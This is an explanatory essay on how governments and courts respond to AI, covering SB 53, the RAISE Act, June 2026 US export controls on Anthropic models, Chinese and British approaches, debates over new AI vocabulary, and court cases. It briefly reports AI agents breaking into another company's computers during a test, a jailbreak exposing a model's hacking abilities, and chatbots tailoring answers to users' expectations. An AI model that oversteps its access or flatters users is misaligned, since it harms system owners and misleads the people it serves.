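California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the following January. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The process took about a year from the introduction of SB 53, or just under two years from the introduction of SB 1047.

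New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its sponsors introduced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states' laws make the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Illinois has gone slightly further, with a law (SB 315) that will soon require developers to hire independent auditors.

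California acted quickly in large part because SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have made developers build in a way to shut a model down and exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm. SB 53 mostly requires them to document their safety practices and report safety incidents to the state. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which a large developer could treat as a cost of doing business. Under the EU's rule, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales, a company with sales of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million.

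SB 53 fits current AI better than the EU's Act in one respect, because some of its duties apply even when no product is on sale. Large developers must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But loss of control counts as a critical incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which physically hurt nobody, may not qualify on that ground.

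Congress could also override state laws within months of their taking effect, and companies know this when they decide how much to invest in complying. But the elections made further state action more likely. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and Wiener has won a seat in Congress.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing 30 days before release. Officials had until 1 August to prepare a framework for the testing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much older power against Anthropic.

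At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department telling it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down. Amazon had told officials about a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, that could expose the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

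Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds for the directive. The company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the jailbreak revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders can't check its account because the government hasn't published its evidence.

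The Commerce Department lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, saying that appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June, the department removed the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

Export controls were an awkward tool for this. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that they assume a controlled item moves from one country to another. Anthropic's models stay on servers, mostly in the United States, while customers abroad send questions and receive answers. The government relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even if both people are in the United States. It is debatable whether that idea covers someone typing questions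 to a chatbot. Reddie also notes that shutting the models off for everyone may have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

### Presidential regulation

The legal scholars Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) had described this way of governing a year earlier in *Presidential Regulation*. They use the term "presidential regulation" for cases in which the president regulates an industry directly, bypassing both Congress and the normal work of the agencies. The president relies on broad powers that Congress has handed over, often for emergencies or national security, and on constitutional powers over foreign affairs. Courts review such actions less strictly than ordinary agency rules, and the president has fewer steps to follow because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't bind the president.

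Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that the result is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. One of their examples is Biden's regulation of AI developers, so the criticism isn't aimed at only one party.

The June action isn't a perfect example, since a department sent the letter and the definition concerns the president acting directly. It has the same features, though. American export control law exempts these decisions from the usual notice and comment, and from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term to it, and each of the three criticisms seems to hold:

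- Transparency: the letter gave Anthropic no specific reasons, and the Cato Institute treats the shortage of known facts as itself a problem for the rule of law.
- Accountability: nobody outside the government could comment beforehand, and the talks that ended the restriction were informal.
- Stability: the policy went from voluntary testing to a near-total ban, then to a list of approved American users, then back to general access, all within a month.

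The instability harmed US allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later. People who defend computer systems in allied countries lost a tool for finding weaknesses. In the US, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the new testing scheme can be, given that Anthropic had shown the government its model in advance and still faced the controls.

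Acting this way is defensible, because a rule that took six months to write would have been useless if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared. Meyer and Sitaraman themselves say that presidents turn to these powers partly because Congress is deadlocked and courts have become hostile to ambitious agency rules. The action was also timely, since it came before any known harm from the jailbreak.

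It is hard to judge whether this case shows the government correcting a mistake. It lifted the controls after eighteen days, which is very fast if the order was a mistake. But it might have lifted them because Anthropic had fixed a real problem, or because its customers and allies complained. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials corrected an error or gave in, and other companies can't learn what they should do differently.

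The government could still act fairly quickly under a statute. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would at least have a stated test to meet, although a vague one. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a clear and transparent process. However, Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a draft bill Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers set the bar for blocking a model so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

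### China's quick rules

China's internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, took comments for a month, and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. The measures took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft. The regulator could move this fast partly because it had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and it reused much of what those rules had set up, such as a register of algorithms.

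Consultation changed China's generative AI measures. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version instead requires them to take effective steps to improve it, which a company could do. It also exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The final title includes the word "interim", and the agencies can revise the measures without going through a legislature.

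This is the best record of any government here on timeliness, and a good one on correction. Fit depends on the purpose. The measures suit the regulator's main concern, what chatbots tell the public, and require generated content to reflect "core socialist values". They suit the danger from models in testing much less well, because they exclude systems that aren't open to the public.

The main drawback of China's speed was weaker scrutiny. No elected legislature debated the measures, and a company that disagrees with the regulator has little chance of overturning its decision in court. The regulator also has great power over which chatbots can launch, because services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Other governments could copy the short consultation and the practice of building on existing rules, but a democracy couldn't copy the rest without giving up most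 of the checks that slow it down for good reason.

### Britain's institute

Britain chose to build expertise before legislating. A government white paper in March 2023 proposed principles for existing regulators but no new statute. In April ministers announced a taskforce with £100 million in funding, and by November it had become the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute hires technical staff, tests models before and after release, and publishes research.

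This may be the best approach anyone has tried for noticing, the first step of response. The institute can also change its tests whenever the models change, so it avoids the EU's problem with standards. But it can't order a company to do anything. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not yet passed any.

The institute's access to models depends on the companies and the US government. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The June controls then barred foreign nationals from the model, and Chatham House points out that such limits also shut out foreign safety institutes. A British law could have let Britain set conditions for selling a model there, which would give the institute some bargaining power, but it couldn't have compelled the US government to lift its order.

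### What each government gave up for speed

| Response | First public text to binding effect | Timeliness | Fit | Correction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 51 months to duties, 63 to enforcement | partial | fair, doubtful for testing | too early to say | slow, so little lost to speed |
| EU, high-risk systems | 79 months at least | poor | unknown until standards exist | delay passed in 8 months | protection postponed |
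| US Congress | no law yet | failed | none | none | none |
| White House accord | never binding | early | broad | depends on the companies | force |
| Export controls, June 2026 | about a day | good | poor | fast but unexplained | scrutiny and stability |
| California SB 53 | about 12 months | fairly good | good on internal use, narrow on incidents | possible by amendment | force |
| New York RAISE Act | about 22 months | fair | similar to California | possible by amendment | force |
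| China, generative AI | 4 months | good | good for public chatbots | good | scrutiny |
| Britain | no statute | good at noticing | flexible tests | good for tests | force |

The ratings are judgements, and some could easily change. The EU's fit will look much better if the Commission wins a case over the Hugging Face attack, and California's will look worse if SB 53's reports turn out to be uninformative.

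California's case is the most useful for other democracies, because its legislature held public hearings and votes and still had a law in force within about a year. The debate over SB 1047 had already brought out the main objections, and Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing it, so there was much less left to disagree about when the second bill was introduced. The second bill also dealt mainly with disclosure, which largely avoids the evidence dilemma. To license or stop models, legislators would have to settle how dangerous the models are, which would probably take considerably longer, judging by SB 1047.

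## What is the claim that we have no language yet for transformative AI?

The EU's first draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose models, and lawyers now disagree about whether the finished Act covers attacks during testing. Faster lawmaking would not have solved either problem, because people had trouble saying what kind of thing they were dealing with. Some writers think this trouble is widespread and will get worse as AI improves, because people lack the concepts to describe the technology.

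The claim has no single author. It draws on philosophy, computer science and feminist theory, and its supporters disagree about who lacks which concepts.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the different versions run roughly as follows.

1. Some AI systems, and some of the things they do, fall between the categories people already use, such as person and tool.
2. People who can't describe a situation find it hard to complain about it, to show how common it is, or to say what would put it right.
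3. Legislatures, agencies and courts mostly respond to complaints, evidence and proposed remedies.
4. Institutions therefore do nothing about these situations, or treat them as the nearest familiar thing and direct their effort at the wrong target.
5. Transformative AI would create many more such situations, so faster procedures alone would not let institutions keep pace.

Moor's account of conceptual muddles already contains most of this claim, although he was writing about ordinary computers. Later versions of the claim add that AI may create muddles faster than anyone can clear them up.

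The argument depends mostly on how much trouble people have in describing AI. The more plausible version is that people can describe the new situation, but only at length, in words that listeners misunderstand, or in words that match no existing rule. That would make institutions slower and more likely to make mistakes, but not helpless. The stronger version, that people can't describe some systems at all, is hard to believe, since anyone who gives an example has to describe it.

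A missing concept is also different from a missing word, because people can understand something well without having a name for it. They can also use the same term to mean different things, as they often do with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks.

### LaMDA and the word "sentient"

In June 2022 Google put one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he published his conversations with LaMDA, a chatbot he believed was conscious and a person. Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who had helped evaluate Lemoine's claims, responded in *The Model Is The Message*. They disagreed with Lemoine but thought the argument about sentience had missed something.

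Bratton and Agüera y Arcas point out that LaMDA fitted its answers to what Lemoine seemed to expect. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, could only give replies its programmer had scripted, while LaMDA composed new sentences that suited a particular user's beliefs about it. The two writers think this may be a real kind of intelligence even if LaMDA feels nothing. Anyone who asks only whether LaMDA is sentient has to describe it as either a person or a scripted program, and neither description fits well.

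They conclude, tentatively, that "reality has outpaced the available language". That sentence is about the philosophy of AI, so it doesn't show that legislators are stuck. They say more about governance in a list of seven problems, some of which they think fit no existing category. One is the "Ouroboros Language Problem", named after a snake that eats its own tail. Developers train new models on text that older models wrote, and the results may get narrower or more biased. Another is what happens to human languages if the machines that speak them greatly outnumber people.

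Bratton and Agüera y Arcas explain each of these problems in a few ordinary sentences. The names make the problems easier to refer to, but readers can understand the problems without them. This supports only the weaker version of the argument.

The essay also warns that people who rush to define AI risk "premature ontologization", its term for treating what a technology does now as what it fundamentally is. A legislator who decided in 2022 that AI was a machine for conversation would have had the wrong category for agents that break into computers. Coining new terms early is risky because they can contain this mistake as easily as old ones.

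### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind call for new words in a more literal sense. They start from the premise that people and AI models sort the world differently. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that surprised expert players, and people still don't know what general idea, if any, lay behind it. In chess, a team that included Kim extracted unfamiliar ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues think such ideas need names, and that models also need names for human ideas they handle badly.

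They tested a way of doing this with Gemma, a language model from Google. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word, w, to Gemma's vocabulary and collected prompts containing it, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. They then adjusted the word's embedding, E_w, to push Gemma towards the preferred kind of answer. To do this, they minimised the average of a loss L(x, y_c, y_r), where x is the prompt, y_c the preferred answer and y_r the rejected one. They changed nothing else in the model, so it behaves exactly as before if nobody uses the word.

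In one experiment, Gemma was asked in plain English to ensure that an answer had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, and none of its answers to the test questions did. When a trained new word replaced "ensure", many more answers had the right length.

Another experiment tested variety. Gemma had to find a secret number between 1 and 9 by repeated guessing. Random guessing would find it within ten tries 69 per cent of the time. Gemma guesses 5 and 7 so often that it found the number only about 20 per cent of the time, even with 100 tries. With a new word that the researchers had trained to mean "give a different answer", its guesses became much more varied and it found the number far more often.

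These results are interesting, but they are a long way from public debate. People already understand length and variety, but the model failed to act on them. The new words are also lists of numbers inside one model, so a senator couldn't use them in a hearing. A political term gets its meaning from many people who use it and often disagree, and nobody can set that meaning by minimizing a training loss.

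A third experiment comes closer to the paper's title, because Hewitt and colleagues tried to express one of the model's own standards. They trained a new word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. When they used the word to ask for extremely good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. They worked out what the word meant by reading the answers and describing them in English. The good ones were effusive, and the bad ones were often refusals. Ordinary language was enough to explain the model's concept, at least in this simple case.

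### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

The chapter *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) describes three ways a new technology can upset people's concepts.

- A conceptual gap exists when people have no suitable concept. Philosophers usually distinguish moral agents, such as adult humans, who are responsible for what they do, from moral patients, such as animals that feel pain, whom others can wrong. If an intelligent machine deserved some moral consideration, it might not resemble either.
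- A conceptual overlap exists when more than one concept seems to apply. People tend to see social robots as alive in some sense, while knowing that they aren't.
- A conceptual misalignment exists when a concept seems to fit but using it conflicts with people's values. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause work on their most powerful models, which it called "digital minds". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics replied that such language treats the software as an agent and draws attention away from the companies that should answer for it.

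Medicine offers a good example of a new concept closing a gap. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep some patients breathing after their brains had stopped working. Doctors and families didn't know whether these patients were dead, or whether switching off the machine meant killing them. The concept of brain death, though some people still dispute it, gave doctors rules to follow and, like the 14-day limit for embryos, something to check.

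People may need to invent a concept to close a gap, but an overlap requires them to choose between existing concepts or use different ones for different purposes. With a misalignment, the best response may be to stop using a word. Moor's question about whether a program is an idea, an expression or a process involves an overlap, because all three concepts already existed. The phrase "no language yet" describes only gaps, so it probably exaggerates how much of the trouble comes from missing concepts.

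The categories aren't very sharp, however. Hopster and his co-authors accept that one person may see a gap where another sees an overlap, and that vague concepts are sometimes useful because they leave room for judgement. *What is conceptual disruption*, a later paper, criticises the existing accounts and distinguishes only gaps and conflicts, which can occur at different times in the same episode. The trouble also depends on the concepts a community already has, so one that thinks of objects as having spirits would find a lifelike robot much less confusing.

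### How sexual harassment got its name

The best-known example of the power of a new term began with Carmita Wood, who worked in a physics laboratory at Cornell University. A senior professor there repeatedly touched her and made sexual gestures. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and quit in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. She could say only that her reasons were personal, and the state turned her down.

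In 1975 Wood went to Lin Farley, a former colleague who ran a feminist discussion group. Every woman in the group had experienced something similar. They planned a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. After considering "coercion" and "intimidation", they chose "sexual harassment". "We all needed to be talking about the same thing," Farley later said, according to History.com writer Blakemore. The meeting attracted 275 women, and a survey found that more than three-quarters of those who answered had experienced harassment. Time reports that the speakers included waitresses, factory workers and filmmakers, so the problem went beyond one university.

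The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses Wood's story to explain hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation). *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) quotes her definition. Someone suffers this injustice when they are "frustrated in an attempt to render a significant social experience intelligible", to themselves or to others, in significant part because their group has had too little part in shaping shared concepts. On Fricker's account, Wood suffered this wrong in addition to the harassment, because she had no concept like sexual harassment to explain to the official why she had left.

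Fricker's further claim that Wood couldn't make proper sense of her own experience looks weak. Clanchy notes that it is hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to take her complaint to a feminist group. Berenstain, in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, cites the transcript of Wood's benefits hearing, in which Wood called the professor a "dirty old man" who treated women as inferior beings. Before she left, Wood had also complained to his superior, who dismissed the complaint.

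Berenstain adds that Black women had analysed this kind of abuse long before 1975. Nancy White, who did paid work for more than sixty years, told an interviewer that white men harassed Black women because nobody could stop them. If White and Wood understood what was happening, the people who lacked the concept were mainly those with the power to help. Some of them may have preferred not to learn it, which the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus calls wilful hermeneutical ignorance.

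### Did the word or the movement change the law?

Women went to court over sexual harassment before it had that name. Paulette Barnes, a payroll clerk at the Environmental Protection Agency, sued after she refused a supervisor's advances and lost her job. A federal court dismissed her case in August 1974. The ruling is the earliest of six district court opinions on the subject listed in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, which recounts that the other side in these cases treated the women's grievances as personal matters or bad manners.

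The first success came in April 1976, when Diane Williams won *Williams v. Saxbe*, according to Smith College. But that November, more than a year after the term appeared, another court ruled against Adrienne Tomkins' harassment claim, and she won only on appeal. Barnes won her own appeal in 1977. The facts of her case had not changed since 1974, but by then there was a new term, a movement publicising it, and an earlier victory to cite. Her case alone can't show which mattered most.

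To win, the women also needed an older legal concept, sex discrimination, which the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already forbade. Judges accepted that an employer who punished a woman for refusing sex was discriminating against her because of her sex. The Day's *Who coined the term 'sexual harassment'?* quotes the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who says the name and the legal classification together gave survivors a way to hold people accountable.

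The movement probably caused both the word and much of the legal change, and the word then helped the movement. With the word, researchers could ask a survey question and strangers could see they had the same complaint. The word did less to change who held power at work. Blakemore reports that Farley watched with dismay as companies put the term into staff training to defend themselves against lawsuits.

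The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. Wood and the women she met already had the experience and were looking for a name for it. Nobody has lived through transformative AI, so people who name its effects now are guessing what they will be. Also, someone rejected by hiring software may not know that the employer used it, and so needs information more than a new concept.

### Ordinary words may be enough

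Some critics doubt that AI needs a special vocabulary. A listener who knows nothing about machine learning can understand that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test OpenAI was running, and can ask what OpenAI should have done differently. O'Sullivan similarly argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that citizens can debate whether predictive policing should exist without knowing how its software learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

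Hewitt and colleagues reply to a similar objection about understanding models. They accept that a long description can often replace a new word, but ask readers to imagine describing a house each time instead of saying "house". Short words are also easy to combine, as in "courthouse". This is a good argument that short words are convenient, but it does not show that people who use the long description will reach the wrong decision.

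A better reply is that describing an event doesn't always determine which rule applies. "Broke into" suggests a burglar with a purpose. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test worked, and no person is known to have intended the attack. It may be unclear whether a law that depends on somebody's intention applies here, even though everyone understands what happened. The missing concept is then quite narrow, and lawmakers may be able to do without it. For example, they could make whoever runs an agent pay for the damage regardless of intention.

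Clanchy similarly suggests that if the state had paid everyone a sufficient basic income, Wood wouldn't have needed to explain herself to an official in order to live. Changing what people have to prove can sometimes work as well as finding a better word for it.

### People may understand and still refuse

Many people who block AI laws seem to understand them well enough. A "kill switch" for powerful models is easy to understand, but the bill to require one lacked the votes. Mike Johnson opposed having the government slow AI companies down because he thought it unnecessary. Better terminology would not have changed his mind unless his reasons rested on a misunderstanding.

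Disbelief is another possible obstacle. Someone who expects AI to change society over several decades will see little reason to pass emergency powers this year, whatever anyone calls the technology. They may be right, in which case the people who want faster action are mistaken.

Supporters of the conceptual argument can answer that these obstacles are connected. The other side in the early harassment cases found it easier to call a complaint personal while harassment had no name. A legislator who pictures AI as a chatbot may therefore dismiss a warning about agents. This answer is plausible, but it makes vocabulary only one of several causes. It also can't explain why Wood's employer dismissed a complaint she had made clearly.

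### Who gains from talk of an unprecedented technology

In his December 2025 essay, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) helps the companies building AI. By warning of a catastrophe that only they can prevent, they attract investment, present themselves as guardians and avoid democratic control. Meanwhile, governments neglect warehouse workers whose every movement is tracked by software, and people who look at violent images all day to train content filters.

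He agrees that "language shapes possibility", which is why the new vocabulary worries him. He argues that "AGI" makes a disputed idea sound like the natural next stage of AI, and that "alignment", the usual term for getting AI systems to do what people want, makes a political question sound technical. He would therefore accept that words can misdirect institutions, but thinks AI companies and their allies have already supplied too many misleading ones. Critics of the term "pre-embryo" made a similar complaint in the 1980s.

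Google employees wrote or co-wrote two of the texts that call for a new vocabulary. That is a reason to check what the texts propose, but neither proposes weaker rules. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas want people to start working on the new problems while many outcomes are still possible.

Some of O'Sullivan's evidence is also weak. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI to show that governments put their strongest demands on future models, but President Trump had revoked it almost eleven months before the essay appeared. Most of the EU's AI Act deals with present uses such as recruitment. Since the essay appeared, fear of advanced models has also hurt the companies, as when the US government made Anthropic suspend two of its models in June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face a month later was an actual harm from advanced AI, although it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

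His argument is more convincing as a warning about excuses. A company facing a lawsuit benefits if people believe its product is too new for any existing law to cover. Anyone who says that no concept fits should therefore have to show which old concepts they tried and where those failed.

### What each view predicts

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

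| Explanation | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People lack concepts | People who agree on the facts and want the same outcome still classify a case differently; a good new term leads to action even though lobbying stays the same | Clear terms circulate for years and nothing changes |
| Ordinary words suffice | Officials settle new AI cases with old categories, and courts rarely overturn them | Similar cases keep getting opposite answers |
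| Interests block action | Positions follow money and party, and better definitions change few votes | Opponents change sides once somebody clarifies a term |
| People don't believe the forecasts | Demonstrations and incidents change minds without any new vocabulary | People accept the forecasts but still can't say what they want done |
| The talk serves AI companies | Companies use grand terms most when they want money or lighter rules, and present harms get less attention as the terms spread | The talk regularly brings companies rules they oppose |

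Historical cases will rarely show whether the obstacle is a lack of concepts or politics, because a new term tends to arrive along with a movement or a disaster. Researchers could test this better with an experiment in which they give two groups of legislative staff the same facts about an AI incident, but explain a new concept to only one group. Both groups would then say who was responsible, pick out similar incidents from a list and propose a remedy. If the group with the concept did clearly better, a lack of concepts would be a real obstacle. If both groups understood the incident equally well but divided by party over the remedy, the obstacle would more likely be political.

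## How do courts decide when the law has no category for AI?

A legislature that can't agree on what an AI system is can put the question off for years, but a judge has to answer it once somebody sues, even if no statute mentions AI. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because there was no law of churns.

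### Reasoning by analogy

Judges usually deal with a new thing by comparing it with an older one. They look for settled cases with similar facts, work out which facts mattered, and ask whether the new case shares them. If it does, they apply the same rule; otherwise they "distinguish" the old case and look for a better match. Most new things resemble several old ones, so the choice of comparison often settles who wins.

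Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) gives the example of *Davis v. Davis*, in which a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody. An appeals court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court decided that embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the couple's interests directly. Rejecting both categories was probably fairer to the couple, but it made it harder for later couples to predict how a court would rule.

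Judges may also pick a comparison because they like the outcome it produces. When trains injured animals, Illinois courts had to decide whether a railway line was more like a highway or private land. They called it a public thoroughfare in one case and took the opposite view in a later one, and the railway company won both times.

### Four kinds of legal problem

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow new technology into four kinds:

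1. The technology may need rules of its own. Nobody needed traffic laws before there were wheeled vehicles.
2. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. A rule giving custody to a child's "mother" became ambiguous once IVF allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth.
3. An existing rule may cover too much or too little. American courts normally accepted a business record without its author's testimony only if it was the original or the first permanent copy. Computers kept overwriting their records, so the rule shut out perfectly good evidence.
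4. A rule may become obsolete. Some American states let farmers claim for damage by stray cattle only if they had put up a proper fence, in order to keep land open for grazing. Barbed wire made fences so cheap that farmers closed the land off anyway.

Courts handle the second problem best, because they routinely work out how rules apply. They can partly address the third by reading a rule in light of its purpose, as many did when they began to admit computer printouts as evidence. They can do much less about the other two. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed letting judges in effect repeal outdated statutes, but Bennett Moses thinks obsolescence causes too few of the problems to justify giving judges that much power. She expected expert agencies to settle many uncertainties before they reached a judge. Since *Loper Bright*, American judges have had to settle more of them on their own.

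### From wiretaps to phone location

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. In the 1920s, federal agents listened to the phone calls of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, for months without a warrant. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was not a search, because the agents had tapped the wires outside his home and taken no physical object. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, comparing a phone call to a sealed letter, which officials needed a warrant to open.

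Congress restricted wiretapping by statute in 1934, but the Court kept its physical intrusion test until *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a phone booth where Charles Katz placed bets. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", so it no longer mattered that the agents had stayed outside.

In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment does not protect information people hand over to a bank or phone company. Investigators later used that rule to get 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, nearly 13,000 points, without a search warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the rule to these records. Chief Justice John Roberts compared them to data from an ankle monitor, which the wearer does not choose to share. Carpenter's conviction still stood,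 because an appeals court found that the investigators had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

The Court took 39 years to correct *Olmstead*, which shows how long a poor comparison can last once lower courts have to follow it.

### How high land ownership reaches

An old legal maxim held that a landowner also owns the air above the land, up to the heavens. Applied literally, it would have made every flight a trespass against thousands of people. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), a North Carolina couple complained that military planes flew 83 feet above their chicken farm. About 150 chickens had died by flying into walls in fright.

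Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the maxim "has no place in the modern world". Landowners kept the airspace they could use, and the government had to compensate the Causbys because its flights were so low and frequent that they took part of the couple's property. The decision was easier because in 1926 Congress had opened the airspace above a safe minimum height to public use, so the judges had to deal only with planes flying lower than that. They could also see who had been harmed.

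### Can a machine be an author?

American judges have had no comparable federal statute for AI. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* describes how the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that his software, the Creativity Machine, had made. He listed the software as the sole author and himself only as the owner, and the Copyright Office refused the application.

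The US Copyright Act doesn't define "author", as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes, so in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington looked at what the rest of the Act assumes about authors. For example, copyright normally lasts for a number of years after the author's death, which makes no sense for software. The court concluded that the author must be human. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) adds that the Court could still take up the question in another case.

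Thaler's claim was fairly easy to reject because he had told the Copyright Office that no human made the picture. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court said he had raised this too late. It therefore didn't decide how much a person has to contribute to count as the author, which matters far more to people who make pictures with AI.

### Is a chatbot's output speech or a product?

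In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after using the app. If an app is a product, its maker can be liable for a dangerous design, much as a car maker can. But if the chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment may block most such claims.

Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed in May 2025. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that she wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This distinction works for something like a missing age check, but it is harder to apply when the alleged defect is the kind of thing the chatbot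 tends to say.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from a group that campaigns for free speech, calls Conway's treatment of the First Amendment cursory. She had said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, so she might have changed her mind later. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case. Fortune (2026) adds that they were also settling several similar cases and that the filings contained no admission of liability. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* lists whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech among the questions still in dispute.

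### Who answers for what a chatbot says?

Courts have had less trouble when a company's own chatbot gives customers false information. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, and the airline then refused to pay. The tribunal that heard the case understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

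In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling is well known, but it doesn't bind other courts.

A German court took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries in June 2026. Google argued, among other defences, that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court held Google liable and called the summaries an expression of the company's own business activities. In both cases the judges could use an old category, a company's own statements. Each company claimed that the machine was something new, and stood to gain from that claim.

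### Is training a model copying or learning?

Developers train language models on copies of books, often without permission. US law allows some copying as "fair use", which judges assess by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in northern California applied this test to AI training within two days of each other.

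In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training AI models on copyrighted books was fair use. The writers who sued feared that the model would produce competing books, but Alsup said they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a schoolchild can't quickly produce countless competing works. He thought that AI could flood the market and reduce writers' sales even if it copied none of their sentences, and that training without permission would often be illegal. He still ruled for Meta on training because the writers had offered hardly any evidence of this harm.

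Alsup's comparison is reasonable as a description of training, since a model, like a pupil, can pick up general patterns from a book. Chhabria's objection is stronger on market harm, which depends heavily on the amount of competing work.

Alsup also ruled that fair use didn't cover the library Anthropic had built from millions of pirated books. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, before any appeals court had reviewed his ruling on training. Long notes in *AI v. the Law* that the Supreme Court has not decided whether scraping material from the web is fair use.

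### Who visits a website when an AI agent shops?

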